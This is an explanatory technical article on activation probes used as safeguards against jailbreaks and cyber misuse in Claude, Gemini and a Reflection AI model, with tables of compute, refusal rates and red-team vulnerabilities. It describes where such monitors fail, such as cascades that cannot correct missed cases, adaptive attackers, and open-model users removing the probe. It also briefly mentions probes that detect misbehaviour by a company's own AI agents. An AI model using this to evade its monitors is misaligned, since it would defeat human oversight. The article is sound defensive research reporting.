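A probe is a small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input. The simplest kind is a logistic regression on the activations hₜ at each token t, with the logit w · hₜ + b. The developer keeps the language model fixed and fits w and b to examples of harmful and harmless text, so a probe is much closer to the detector networks trained on attacks than to Mahalanobis distance.

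The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

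Training is less simple than the formula because a probe has to score every token, while the label usually covers the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning, although that part is harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by the exponential of its averaged logit. In a harmful exchange with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 2, the third position gets 99.5% of the weight, so the low scores at the beginning add almost nothing to the loss. A confidently high score anywhere in a harmless exchange still gets a heavy penalty.

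The probe's training labels came from a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model that the probe reads, although labels from synthetic data worked about as well. Such a system detects harm from activations but still relies on text to define it.

### A probe and a text classifier in one safeguard

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe monitors every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

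z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, and a system with a threshold of 0 would let the reply continue. If the text classifier gives 1 instead, the result is 1.55 and the system would block the reply.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, as a "shadow deployment", which records decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate was below 0.05%. A detector with the 5% false positive rate common in image research would refuse a hundred times as many queries.

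The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers, and the last column shows serious vulnerabilities per million attempts by testers.

| System | Compute | Queries refused | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
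| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

When two text classifiers ran in sequence, the smaller one read all the traffic and used about 77% of the compute. The larger one read about 10% of the traffic and used the remaining 6.4 units. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe removes nearly all of its compute. The larger one then reads 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10%, which reduces its compute to about 3.5 units, the total for the new system.

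The gain in robustness is much less certain. The last row is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If the new system were as vulnerable as the one in the row above, testers would have found one or none about half the time. The guarded models and the rewards for testers also differed between the two rows. So the probe cut the safeguard's computation by a factor of about eight without any visible loss of robustness, but the test can't show that it made the safeguard stronger. The new system also refused slightly more queries than the two text classifiers did.

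Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence that the signals complement each other. They tested detectors on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, setting each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe almost matched the Haiku classifier, and averaging the two did substantially better than either alone. Adding a smaller text classifier to the Haiku one helped much less, although that pair takes more compute to run. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than those of the smaller text classifier did, so the probe tended to make different mistakes.

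This is close to the test that the image experiments lacked, because it compares adding a hidden-layer score with adding a second detector of the same kind. But it doesn't show that the hidden layers caused the improvement. The probe was already a better detector than the smaller text classifier, and it used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier, so some of the benefit may come from the larger model's better understanding of the text. Cunningham and colleagues also chose each pair's weights on the test data, though equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

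The text classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. The same is true of any system that runs a fast check before a slow one. A low escalation threshold reduces the misses, and the extra false alarms are tolerable because escalation alone doesn't cause a refusal.

### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They monitored the prompts but not the replies. Their cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is clearly low, flags it if the score is clearly high, and passes it to a language model if the score is in between.

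Long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, with an average score of 5, sits inside 100,000 tokens of code with an average score of −1. A probe that averages over all the tokens gives −0.99 and misses the request. Taking the highest score of any token would catch it, but in a long harmless prompt, one of the many tokens could also score high. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. They trained it only on shorter prompts, because training an earlier design on long ones cost 22 times as much.

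| Detector | False positives, ordinary short prompts | False positives, ordinary long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns | Missed, known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
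| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The selected probe caught more of the long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash did, while Flash caught more of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, so combining them should help. On an overall error measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. According to the paper, one of its other probes outperformed all the language models, but Flash has the lowest error in its results table. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

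Google has since deployed probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment but give no refusal rate for real traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with activation probes followed by a model-based reviewer. That system is mainly for detecting misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents rather than hostile prompts.

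### A probe that does better than text monitors

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) do without the text classifier. They built their Iris Cyber Probe at the AI company Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe, which has about 350,000 parameters, feeds the activations of one layer into a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the conversation. They trained it on about a million passages from long conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools. A language model labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that they asked to score the same text. They set the thresholds for both to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

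| Test | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations containing harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

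The lead of 20 percentage points is in finding where the harm occurs. The two were nearly equal at this setting in deciding whether a conversation contains any harm, although the probe led by 80% to 65% at a stricter setting. Most of the harmless passages that the probe flagged were in harmful conversations. It flagged 21% of the harmless passages in those conversations, compared with 0.8% in conversations that were harmless throughout. Some of the flagged passages may have been mislabelled, since many looked harmful when the researchers read them.

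The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on the kind of labels used in the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. A text classifier trained on the same million passages would be a fairer comparison. Text monitors already did better than the probe on isolated requests when false positives had to be rare, and they flagged fewer harmless coding sessions, though they judged each session as a whole. Alfano and colleagues didn't test the probe combined with a text monitor.

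They also measured how much a probe slows a working system. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. Both setups lose a little output because the server holds back each token until the probe has scored it. Like other hidden-layer detectors, a probe needs retraining when the developer replaces the model, whereas a separate text classifier can keep working.

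### Attackers who can test the safeguard

Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no feedback from the probe when they built those attacks, so this was a detector-unaware test. Image detectors often passed such tests and then failed against attackers who knew about the detector. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

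The testing behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* was tougher, because people spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking the live system and could adjust to its refusals. None found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. These testers couldn't inspect the activations or follow gradients through the probe, as attackers on image detectors usually can. That limit is realistic for a closed model, but someone who downloads an open model doesn't face it and can leave the probe out.

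Hours of human testing are also becoming a weaker guide to robustness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Refusal rates depend on policy as much as on the detector. Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5 is weak evidence of how often users of a more capable model will be refused.
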